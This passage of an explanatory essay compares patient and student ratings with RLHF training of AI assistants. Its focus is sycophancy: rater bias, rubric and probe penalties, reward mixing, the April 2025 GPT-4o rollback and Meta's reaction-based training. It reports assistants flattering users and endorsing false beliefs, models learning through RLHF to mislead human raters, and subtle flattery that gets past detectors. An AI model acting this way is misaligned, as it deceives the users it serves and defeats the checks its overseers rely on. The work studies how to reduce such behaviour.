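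So a hospital that pursues good patient ratings may well gain something worthwhile, while a university that pursues good student ratings may gain very little. But all of these studies examine whether ratings track quality, not whether paying for ratings makes doctors or lecturers less candid. The pain episode shows how hard that second question is to answer, even when the whole country uses one survey.

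### What a fixed survey protects

Neither institution controls all four parts of its measure, but both control more than the optimistic argument allows.

| Part of control | US hospital | University |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions | CMS; the hospital can add up to 12 | Usually the university, sometimes after talks with a union |
| Who answers them | A random sample of patients, under CMS's rules | Students on the course who choose to reply |
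| How much the score counts | CMS sets its weight in Medicare payment; the hospital sets its weight in staff pay | The university, within its agreements with staff |
| What other measures stand beside it | CMS sets the rest of the payment score; the hospital can add its own | The university, for example through peer review |

A hospital's main handicap is that it can't rewrite the survey itself, but a standard survey also has benefits. Because every hospital asks the same questions in the same way, patients can compare hospitals and regulators can tell whether one is getting worse. Even the managers who wanted HCAHPS modernized named its standard questions as one of its strengths. A university that rewrites its form loses this ability to compare results. After Oregon changed its form in 2019, nobody there could compare a lecturer's new results with the old averages, however poorly those averages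 measured teaching.

A fixed survey also prevents the people it scores from controlling the measure. A hospital can't soften the questions or send the survey only to patients who went home happy, and federal rules forbid it to offer patients gifts such as cookies for filling in HCAHPS. The ban on "Always" buttons suggests that hospitals are tempted to influence the answers. Student ratings have much weaker protection. In an experiment by Hessler and colleagues (2018), groups of medical students who were given chocolate cookies in class rated both the teacher and the course material higher than groups who weren't.

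## Choosing the raters and what they are told to reward

A developer can choose its raters and tell them what to look for, whereas a hospital has to let its own patients rate it, including those who went home without the antibiotics they wanted. The developer's choices matter a great deal because the later stages of training amplify whatever the raters favor.

### How a written rule becomes a reward

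OpenAI's 2022 instructions to the contractors for InstructGPT covered helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes conflict. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. So OpenAI trained the reward model on different priorities from the ones it used to judge the assistant. For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told contractors to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. That works for most requests, but raters then judge as customers, who don't always want to hear a correction. Even contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

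A reward model of this kind is not given the raters' instructions, so a written rule affects the reward only as far as raters follow it. If the rule forbids confirming false beliefs, but raters miss a third of those beliefs and choose the friendlier answer when they do, the reward model will learn partly to penalize confirming false beliefs and partly to reward friendliness.

Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, argues that a single score doesn't show whether people disliked an answer because it was false or because it interrupted the conversation. Training may then discourage admissions of uncertainty along with errors. Parris offers no data for this.

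A rubric lists what an answer should and shouldn't contain, and a model grader checks each item, so the reasons for a score stay separate until the points are added up. For the user who thinks antibiotics cured a cold, a made-up rubric could give 5 points for saying that antibiotics don't work on colds, 3 for explaining that colds clear up on their own and 1 for a kind tone, and subtract 5 for advice on getting the same drug next time. An answer that kindly corrects the user and explains why scores 9. An answer that sympathizes, avoids the question and explains how to ask for the drug scores −4. But the rubric penalizes the second answer only because its writer thought of that evasion. It has no item for flattery, so an answer that praises the user's judgment for three paragraphs and puts the correction and explanation at the end would also score 9.

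Rubrics let developers use expert knowledge without having an expert read every answer. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of health advice, OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a model grades answers against them. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used rubrics for training in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and on health questions their models did better than models trained on a single overall grade from a model judge. HCAHPS also has separate questions about different parts of care, but a hospital can't write a new set for each patient.

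### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models as the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) writes that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The facts in an answer shouldn't change with the way a user phrases the question, and even white lies meant to comfort someone break the rules. The document also has worked examples, which are closer to what a rater would need. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a late-night McDonald's meal. The acceptable and unacceptable answers are about equally warm, but only the acceptable one mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

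Applying such rules takes judgment. In another example, a user shares a definition of the electoral college and calls it "kind of bad". OpenAI labels it sycophantic to reply that the definition is great and needs no changes, presumably because the praise is uncritical, even though this contradicts the user's stated opinion. A rater who had learned only to mark down agreement would not have marked this reply down.

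Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document about the values it wants its assistant, Claude, to have. Claude should avoid sycophancy, and should avoid encouraging heavy use or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only as "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is, and lists flattery among the things people often see as corrosive. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This seems like the right standard, but a rater who sees one conversation has little basis for judging whether the user would. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic describes saying something hard to hear as a way of caring for a person, provided it isn't harsh.

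OpenAI has separate rules for flattery and commercial motives. Its rule against sycophancy is a default that a user or a company building on its models can override with an explicit instruction. Neither can override the rule that forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this second rule as a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Because the commitment excludes only "non-beneficial" time, OpenAI still decides which extra time is good for the user.

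The companies also differ in what they disclose about how they use these documents in training. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write sample conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, and the company can train later versions of Claude on the results. OpenAI says it trains models to follow the Model Spec and tests them against it, but leaves its exact training methods out of the document because they change. Readers can therefore see the rule against flattery but not how much reward an assistant loses for breaking it.

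Developers can revise such rules far faster than CMS can revise HCAHPS. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, the latest of which clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. But a new rule changes nothing until developers use it in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec, accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it, or produce the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to new situations.

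*SpecEval* (2025) used AI models to judge how well other models follow their developers' published rules. Across 16 models from six developers, it found differences in compliance of up to 20%. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a user unrealistic guarantees where the rule called for rational optimism. OpenAI reports that its newer models follow the Model Spec better on its own tests.

### When people rate answers to their own questions

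Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement to accuracy. Raters may find the agreeing answer kinder to the user, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them.

If shared mistakes are a large part of the problem, it matters whether the rater also wrote the request. Someone who writes that antibiotics cured their cold presumably believes it, but a stranger rating the answer may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophantic assistants when people rate answers to their own requests than when they rate answers to someone else's.

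Independent raters help less the more common a mistake is. Suppose, for example, that people who believe in antibiotics for colds choose an answer that agrees with that belief over one that corrects it 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. If users who hold the belief rate their own conversations, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If strangers rate them and 30% of the strangers hold the belief, it wins only 45%, and the reward model learns to favor correction. But if 80% of the strangers hold the belief, the agreeing answer wins 70%.

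Patients and students always rate the care or teaching they themselves received. If the conjecture is right, hospitals and universities cannot avoid the more biased arrangement, while a developer can avoid it by having strangers do the rating. The developer loses that advantage when it trains on users' thumbs-up clicks.

The conjecture still needs a direct test. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues scored answers with existing reward models and didn't compare groups of raters. The best-known evidence on raters' preferences doesn't test it directly either. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed about 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances by more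 than about six percentage points. However, the hired workers who made these comparisons weren't independent, because they were rating replies in conversations they had written themselves. A proper test would give the same requests and answers both to the people who wrote the requests and to strangers, and compare their choices.

In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi found that AI models were more likely to side with a counterargument when a user raised it in conversation than when they judged it side by side with the original answer. This supports using graders outside the conversation, though it is weak evidence about whether people behave the same way.

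Independent raters also know less about the situation of the person being helped. Only the patient knows whether the doctor's explanation made sense to them, and only the user knows whether a suggested apology suits the friend they quarreled with. A developer that relies entirely on independent raters may get more accurate judgments of facts but worse judgments of whether the answer helped.

### Raters who can't check the answer

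Independence doesn't help a rater who can't tell which answer is right. In a test by Sharma and colleagues using 266 common misconceptions, people usually preferred a truthful answer to a persuasive one that agreed with the misconception, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot. Instructions to reward truthfulness wouldn't have solved this, because a rater who believes the wrong answer will reward it thinking it is true.

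Training can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people judged models' answers under time limits, before and after the models went through RLHF. The trained models were no better at the tasks but better at convincing people. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. This is reward hacking, and in these tasks answers that only looked right were probably easier to produce than right ones.

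The obvious remedy is to hire raters who know the subject and give them time to check the answers. This is an advantage over a patient survey, since a pharmacist will rarely believe that antibiotics cure colds. But specialists are expensive, and users ask about everything. Also, for many personal questions, no specialist's answer would settle the matter.

### Model graders and the preferences they inherit

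Model graders are cheap enough to check every answer against a written rule. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this approach, because feedback based on rules or on a model's oversight could avoid the biases of human raters. Whether it does depends on where the grader's preferences came from. The grader is usually an assistant too, often one that a developer has already trained on human approval.

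Sharma and colleagues found a clear case of inherited preference in the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant from 2023. When the truthful alternative was a short statement that the user was wrong, the reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. This happened much less often when the truthful answer also explained the mistake, but still about 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. So part of the apparent preference for flattery was a reasonable preference for fuller answers.

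The researchers also added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the same reward model scored it. When they selected the highest-scoring answers, these were less sycophantic than the ones selected without the request. The added request changed which answers scored highest without new raters or new data. Hospitals have no comparable way to change what their patients reward.

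Current graders can work from more detailed criteria. Anthropic has used one to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), says the grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude may be more sycophantic on these two topics, but the grader also has few facts to check there, so its errors may be more common too. If Anthropic used the same criteria as a reward, Claude would be trained on those errors along with the correct judgments.

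Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained on written criteria of this kind. Its *Kimi K2* technical report (2025) describes a model that graded answers against a rubric that forbade opening with a compliment to the user or the question. Moonshot acknowledges that other parts of the rubric, which discourage hedging and self-qualification, may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. An assistant trained this way may stop praising questions but still sound more certain than the evidence supports.

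## Subtracting reward for agreement with a false belief

Better raters and clearer rules can keep some of the preference for agreement out of the reward. A developer can correct for the rest by subtracting an agreement penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large this penalty has to be. They assume that the developer can tell when an answer agrees, which is much of the difficulty in practice.

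### When training amplifies agreement

Take one request in which the user signals a false belief, such as that antibiotics cured their cold. Some of the answers that the starting model might give endorse the belief, and the others correct it. Since idealized training weights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, Shapira and colleagues compare two numbers. The average weight of the agreeing answers is $m_1$, and the average weight of the correcting answers is $m_0$. Both averages count an answer in proportion to how often the starting model gives it. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, training changes this probability by

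$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

So agreement rises when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, meaning that agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. Under light optimization pressure, comparing the average rewards of agreeing and non-agreeing answers is enough.

A gap in reward between the groups can come only from comparisons in which raters chose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. It may be wider when people rate answers to their own requests. But a developer can't tell which group has the higher average reward just by counting how often agreement wins. Suppose that nine out of ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the tenth is so crude that it loses 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons, but the fitted reward is slightly lower for agreement on average, because the crude answers get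 a very low reward. Light training on this reward would reduce agreement, but training at $\beta = 1$ would increase it, because by then the model would rarely give the crude answers.

### How often rewards favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on questions from an existing sycophancy test, most of them about general knowledge. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged an answer the model had already given and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

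Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with suggestions. Correcting answers scored higher on the remaining prompts, so light training on this reward should make an assistant less sycophantic on those.

To check that the gap predicts behavior, the researchers had a different model write $N$ answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-$N$ selection. A larger $N$ means more optimization pressure. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A model also agreed with users more often after RLHF than before.

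The figure of 30 to 40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they probably also differed in tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would then seem to reward agreement. The reward models were also small, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The rate was similar across this range, but companies often use much larger reward models that outsiders can't test.

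### The smallest sufficient penalty

The smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement on a given request is to subtract

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief. This multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by $m_0/m_1$, which brings their average weight down to that of the correcting answers. Training then leaves the rate of agreement where it started. If the reward already favors correction, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing changes.

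The penalty subtracts the same amount from every answer that agrees with the false belief, so it changes the rest of training as little as possible. Training can still favor a clear correction over a muddled one, or a kind one over a harsh one, as strongly as before.

Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every request would take too much computation, and the results might not apply to new requests, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all requests that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps average agreement at its starting level, so an assistant may still become more sycophantic on some topics and less so on others.

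They did not test the penalty in training, and write that this part of their work "remains theoretical". It is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves noticeably more of an assistant's usefulness than a cruder one would.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. The untrained model agrees with the user about antibiotics 30% of the time. Every answer that agrees with the user earns a reward of 1.0, every answer that corrects the user earns 0.6, and $\beta$ is 2.

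An agreeing answer has weight $e^{2 \times 1.0} \approx 7.39$ and a correcting answer has weight $e^{2 \times 0.6} \approx 3.32$. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives $0.3 \times 7.39 \approx 2.22$ for agreement and $0.7 \times 3.32 \approx 2.32$ for correction. After rescaling, the trained model agrees about 49% of the time.

The formula gives a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\log(7.39/3.32) = 0.4$, which is the difference between the two rewards. With the penalty, answers that agree with the false belief and answers that correct it both receive a reward of 0.6, and agreement returns to 30%.

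Halving $\beta$ to 1 is like an institution making a survey score count for less. Agreement with the false belief still rises, to about 39%. Halving $\beta$ also weakens everything else the reward encourages. A hospital that halves the weight of patient ratings in its bonuses gives doctors less reason to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, but also less reason to listen to patients. To copy the penalty, the hospital would have to check prescriptions against patients' records and deduct something for each unnecessary one.

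All of this assumes a perfect detector. Suppose instead that 12 of the original 30 percentage points are soft endorsements that the detector misses, such as an answer mentioning that many people feel better after antibiotics. These keep their reward of 1.0, while the reward for open agreement drops to 0.6.

| Made-up training run | Open agreement | Soft endorsement | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
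| Before training | 18% | 12% | 30% |
| No penalty, $\beta = 2$ | 29% | 19.5% | 49% |
| No penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 23% | 16% | 39% |
| Penalty of 0.4, perfect detector | 18% | 12% | 30% |
| Penalty of 0.4, detector misses soft endorsement | 16% | 23% | 39% |
| Penalty of 1.25, same faulty detector | 3% | 27% | 30% |

With the faulty detector, the penalty of 0.4 reduces total agreement from 49% to 39%, but soft endorsement rises from 19.5% without a penalty to about 23%. A developer who checked the result with the same detector would see agreement fall from 18% to 16% during training and conclude that the penalty had worked better than intended.

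Raising the penalty to 1.25 brings total agreement back to 30%, but nearly all of it is now soft endorsement, which the detector can't identify. Users may also find it harder to recognize.

In this example, halving the pressure gives the same total agreement as the penalty with a detector that catches 60% of agreement, and less of that agreement is hidden. The penalty does leave the rest of the reward at full strength, but whether it reduces total agreement more than making the score count for less depends on how good the detector is.

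### Building a detector

A developer could ask another AI model, or train a small classifier, to judge whether each answer agrees with the user. Either would also have to judge whether the user's belief is false, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage an assistant from confirming that antibiotics don't work on colds. Such a penalty could do a lot of damage, since raters often have good reasons for liking agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest preferences for validation were often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

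Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built an early penalty of this kind. They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. They applied it to the reward model as it scored an answer, and subtracted a multiple of the probe's sycophancy score from the reward. When they trained the probe only on questions of opinion, it learned to flag any agreement. So they added examples in which the user was sometimes right, and labeled an answer sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. The full training set had only about 400 examples.

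Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty on requests for feedback about poems. The user said they liked or disliked the poem, and the researchers measured how much this changed the tone of the feedback. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers with the reward model UltraRM made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while selecting with the penalized reward made it depend less. With another reward model, Starling, selection reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Starling was trained on preferences generated by AI, so it may have learned less human bias, though the researchers suggest that it may also have been too small to learn to favor flattery.

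This is encouraging because undeserved praise for a poem is a kind of sycophancy that a detector for false beliefs would miss. But Papadatos and Freedman only selected among finished answers. They didn't train the model that wrote those answers, so it couldn't learn to write flattery that the probe doesn't detect.

In *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026) propose, but haven't tested, a penalty for answers that mirror a young user's mood too closely in emotional conversations. The penalty applies only above a set level of similarity, so that training doesn't push the assistant toward being negative. Because it measures mood rather than judgment, it could penalize an answer that shares a teenager's distress before questioning the belief behind it.

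### OpenAI's sycophancy reward for GPT-5

When training GPT-5, a commercial assistant released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal. Earlier, after withdrawing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it had changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI turned to training because, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than further training.

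OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with the latest version of GPT-4o. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

These are large improvements, and the figures from real use are more persuasive because users' messages didn't come from a prepared test. They are the best public evidence that a developer can train a commercial assistant to be much less sycophantic within months, whereas removing the pain questions from HCAHPS took more than three years.

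But the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the sycophancy reward. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) also mentions teaching the model with examples that would normally lead to over-agreement. OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the reward to isolate its effect, and has published no such comparison.

The figures also can't rule out the failure in the worked example. OpenAI doesn't explain in the system card how it scored responses, or whether it used the same method in training. If it did, a model that had only learned subtler flattery would score better on both the fixed test and the sample from real use. Training against sycophancy also doesn't always carry over to new situations.

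The results from real use are also relative. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so a fall of 69% could mean from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. The fixed test can't be used to estimate that rate, because its prompts were designed to provoke sycophancy. It would also help to know how often GPT-5 wrongly contradicted users who were right, since a model that disagreed more with everyone would appear less sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing sycophancy sometimes makes users less satisfied.

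### When no single answer is to blame

A penalty on individual answers relies on some of the answers in training being visibly sycophantic, but in some training data almost none are. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines OLMo 3, an openly published model whose developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. OLMo 3 became much more likely to abandon its answer to a factual question when a user insisted that it was wrong. But an AI judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones.

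The likely cause is how the developers made the pairs. A large model wrote most of the preferred answers, and a small one wrote most of the rejected answers. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned this difference from answers unrelated to agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise describes sycophancy as spread thinly through such data. Developers could remove more than 70% of the dataset it examines without making the trained model less sycophantic.

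Fel and colleagues reduced this sycophancy by identifying a pattern of internal activity associated with it and penalizing the model whenever its preference for one answer over another depended on that pattern. This kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving nearly all the gains on standard tests, and it worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Adjusting the reward of individual examples did little to reduce sycophancy without also losing what the model gained from DPO, and filtering the data didn't solve the problem either.

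Training against an internal measure can make it less reliable, since the model may start to represent the same thing differently. The original probe became somewhat less reliable, ranking a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one about 98% of the time at first and about 93% by the end. A newly fitted probe still separated them perfectly, so the information hadn't disappeared. A developer who relies on such a probe probably needs to refit it regularly.

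The timing of the penalty matters too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models, and found that preference training wasn't the main cause of the rise in any of them. On one measure, OLMo 3's sycophancy rose 8.0 percentage points when it learned to imitate good responses, 2.2 points during preference training (DPO), and 11.7 points during the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. Fel and colleagues found a much larger effect of DPO on the same model, probably because they tested instead whether it gives in when a user insists.

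Shapira and colleagues' penalty preserves a model's existing sycophancy, so a developer who wants less sycophancy must set the penalty higher than the formula requires. A penalty on agreement probably has little effect when a model trains on mathematics problems, because they rarely include a user's false belief.

### A reward for surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, avoid the need for a detector by adapting the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method from 2004 for getting honest survey answers when nobody can check what is true. It rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

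In this version, the respondents are 64 responses from the same model to one true-or-false question from a user who has stated an opinion. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would say "true", and the reward is calculated from these answers and predictions without using the correct answer. Suppose the user believes antibiotics cure colds, 40 of the responses say this is false, and all 64 predict an even split. "False" is more common than predicted (62.5% against 50%), so it earns $\log(0.625/0.5) \approx 0.22$, while "true" is less common than predicted and earns $\log(0.375/0.5) \approx -0.29$. Each response also earns more for an accurate prediction.

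The researchers prove that, under their assumptions and in a large enough group, repeating the user's opinion earns less reward on average than answering honestly. In their main experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

On the same questions, three of the four other models the researchers tried showed little change or got slightly worse, though all of them held their positions longer in a test with repeated pushback. The fourth eventually gave the same answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion. Its sycophancy score was a perfect zero, but its accuracy had fallen to about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers chose an earlier version of this model by hand, using the correct answers that the method is supposed not to need.

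The theory may not explain the good results either. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions, and not the answers, reduced sycophancy nearly as much in the main model, and the researchers don't know why. They also ran each experiment only once.

Where correct answers are available, other methods need less computation. Training the same model on examples in which the right answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion reduced changed answers to 1%, with about one eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is better suited to questions whose answers nobody has labeled, but so far it has been useful only when there is a fixed set of possible answers, which most requests for advice don't have. It also rewards a model for repeating what it has already learned, even if that is false. A model that had learned from its training data that antibiotics cure colds would become more likely to keep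 giving that answer, even to a user who knew better.

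## Mixing reward models and weighting user approval

An agreement penalty targets one fault. Developers also train an assistant on several reward signals at once so that accuracy, for example, can limit the influence of user approval. But the balance between these signals can shift without anyone deciding to change it, which is roughly how OpenAI explains the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

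### Ways to combine two scores

The simplest blended reward is a weighted sum. With $K$ reward models, it is

$$r(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y)$$

where the weight $w_k$ sets how much the $k$-th model's score counts. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the usual reason for doing this. Any single reward model is a flawed stand-in for what the developer wants, and combining several should reduce the mismatch.

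Suppose that, for the user who believes that antibiotics cured a cold, a correcting answer scores 0.8 on the main reward, which covers accuracy and usefulness, and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1 - w$, the correcting answer scores $0.8 - 0.4w$ overall and the flattering answer scores $0.5 + 0.4w$. The flattering answer therefore scores higher when user approval has more than 37.5% of the weight.

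The change around that point is gradual. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 10. After idealized training, the model gives the correcting answer about 65% of the time when approval has 30% of the weight, and about 35% of the time when it has 45%. The scale of the scores matters as much as the weights. If the approval model gave 0.8 and 1.8 instead of 0.4 and 0.9, the flattering answer would score higher once approval had more than about 23% of the weight.

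Other rules give different winners for the same two answers:

| Rule | Correcting answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% main reward, 30% approval | **0.68** | 0.62 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | **0.70** |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.40 | **0.50** |
| Equal weights, approval capped at 0.6 | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Equal weights, approval counts only if the main reward is at least 0.7 | **0.60** | 0.25 |

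Taking the lower score favors flattery here, because the answer that corrects the user scores low on approval. The rule makes more sense for an ensemble, a group of reward models all meant to measure the same thing, because a low score from one model may mean that the others are wrong.

The last two rules limit how much approval can raise the reward. With the cap, flattery would earn the higher reward only if approval had more than 60% of the weight. To decide where to set a cap, a developer has to know when a higher score stops meaning a better answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one way to find this point by training models to maximize the reward without restraint and comparing their scores with those given by a more trusted "gold" model. Using this method for candor would require a trusted measure of candor, which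 the developer lacks.

A developer can also set minimum standards. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form, in which training maximizes one primary objective while each of the others must reach a threshold. Making accuracy the primary objective, with a minimum level of approval, leaves room for corrections that users don't welcome, whereas maximizing approval with a minimum level of accuracy encourages the assistant to be only as accurate as the threshold requires. A threshold on the average across requests can also leave plenty of flattery on some topics, as can a single agreement penalty for all requests.

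### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its assistant, ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, and that the clicks then probably amplified the model's shift toward sycophancy, because user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

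The made-up scores show how changes that are safe separately can together make flattery win. Suppose the main reward has a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3, so the correcting answer wins. Two teams then each add a signal with a weight of 0.1, and both signals score the answers just as approval does. With one new signal, the combined share of approval and that signal is about 36%, up from 30% for approval alone, and correction still wins. With both, the share rises to about 42%, and flattery wins, even though neither team changed the main reward. Testing the changes one at a time would miss this. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

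Some of the sycophancy may not have come from the reward. OpenAI had seen memory make it worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. More recently, *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

The decision to launch matters as much as the training. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

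The company then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what it calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. The accounts agree that OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against its testers' impressions. It went with the scores, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

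The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of unearned praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode.

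GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG, from late March, was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, a less validating default model, arrived in August, so OpenAI reversed the latest update in about five days but took more than three months to replace the behavior that was already there. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and they describe some users returning for hours a day throughout the spring and summer. HH was available for less than a week, so it can't fully explain these cases and this pattern of use.

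The rollback alone makes this look like a better example of fast correction than it is. A developer can restore an old model overnight, but that also brings back the old model's faults. It can't restore candor alone, because candor is part of the same model as everything else the company wants to keep.

OpenAI announced several changes afterward. Problems with a model's behavior can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good, which addresses the mistake directly. The company also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is less reassuring, because users can also be satisfied in the long term with an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop training on clicks, and by October it had set a new target for daily users.

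### Meta's experiments with users' reactions

Meta has published the weights that OpenAI left out, at least for one experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's assistant on "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. About one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart.

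They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which is 0%, 9% or 23% of the total. Each version answered at least a million real prompts in an A/B test.

| Weight on love reactions | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
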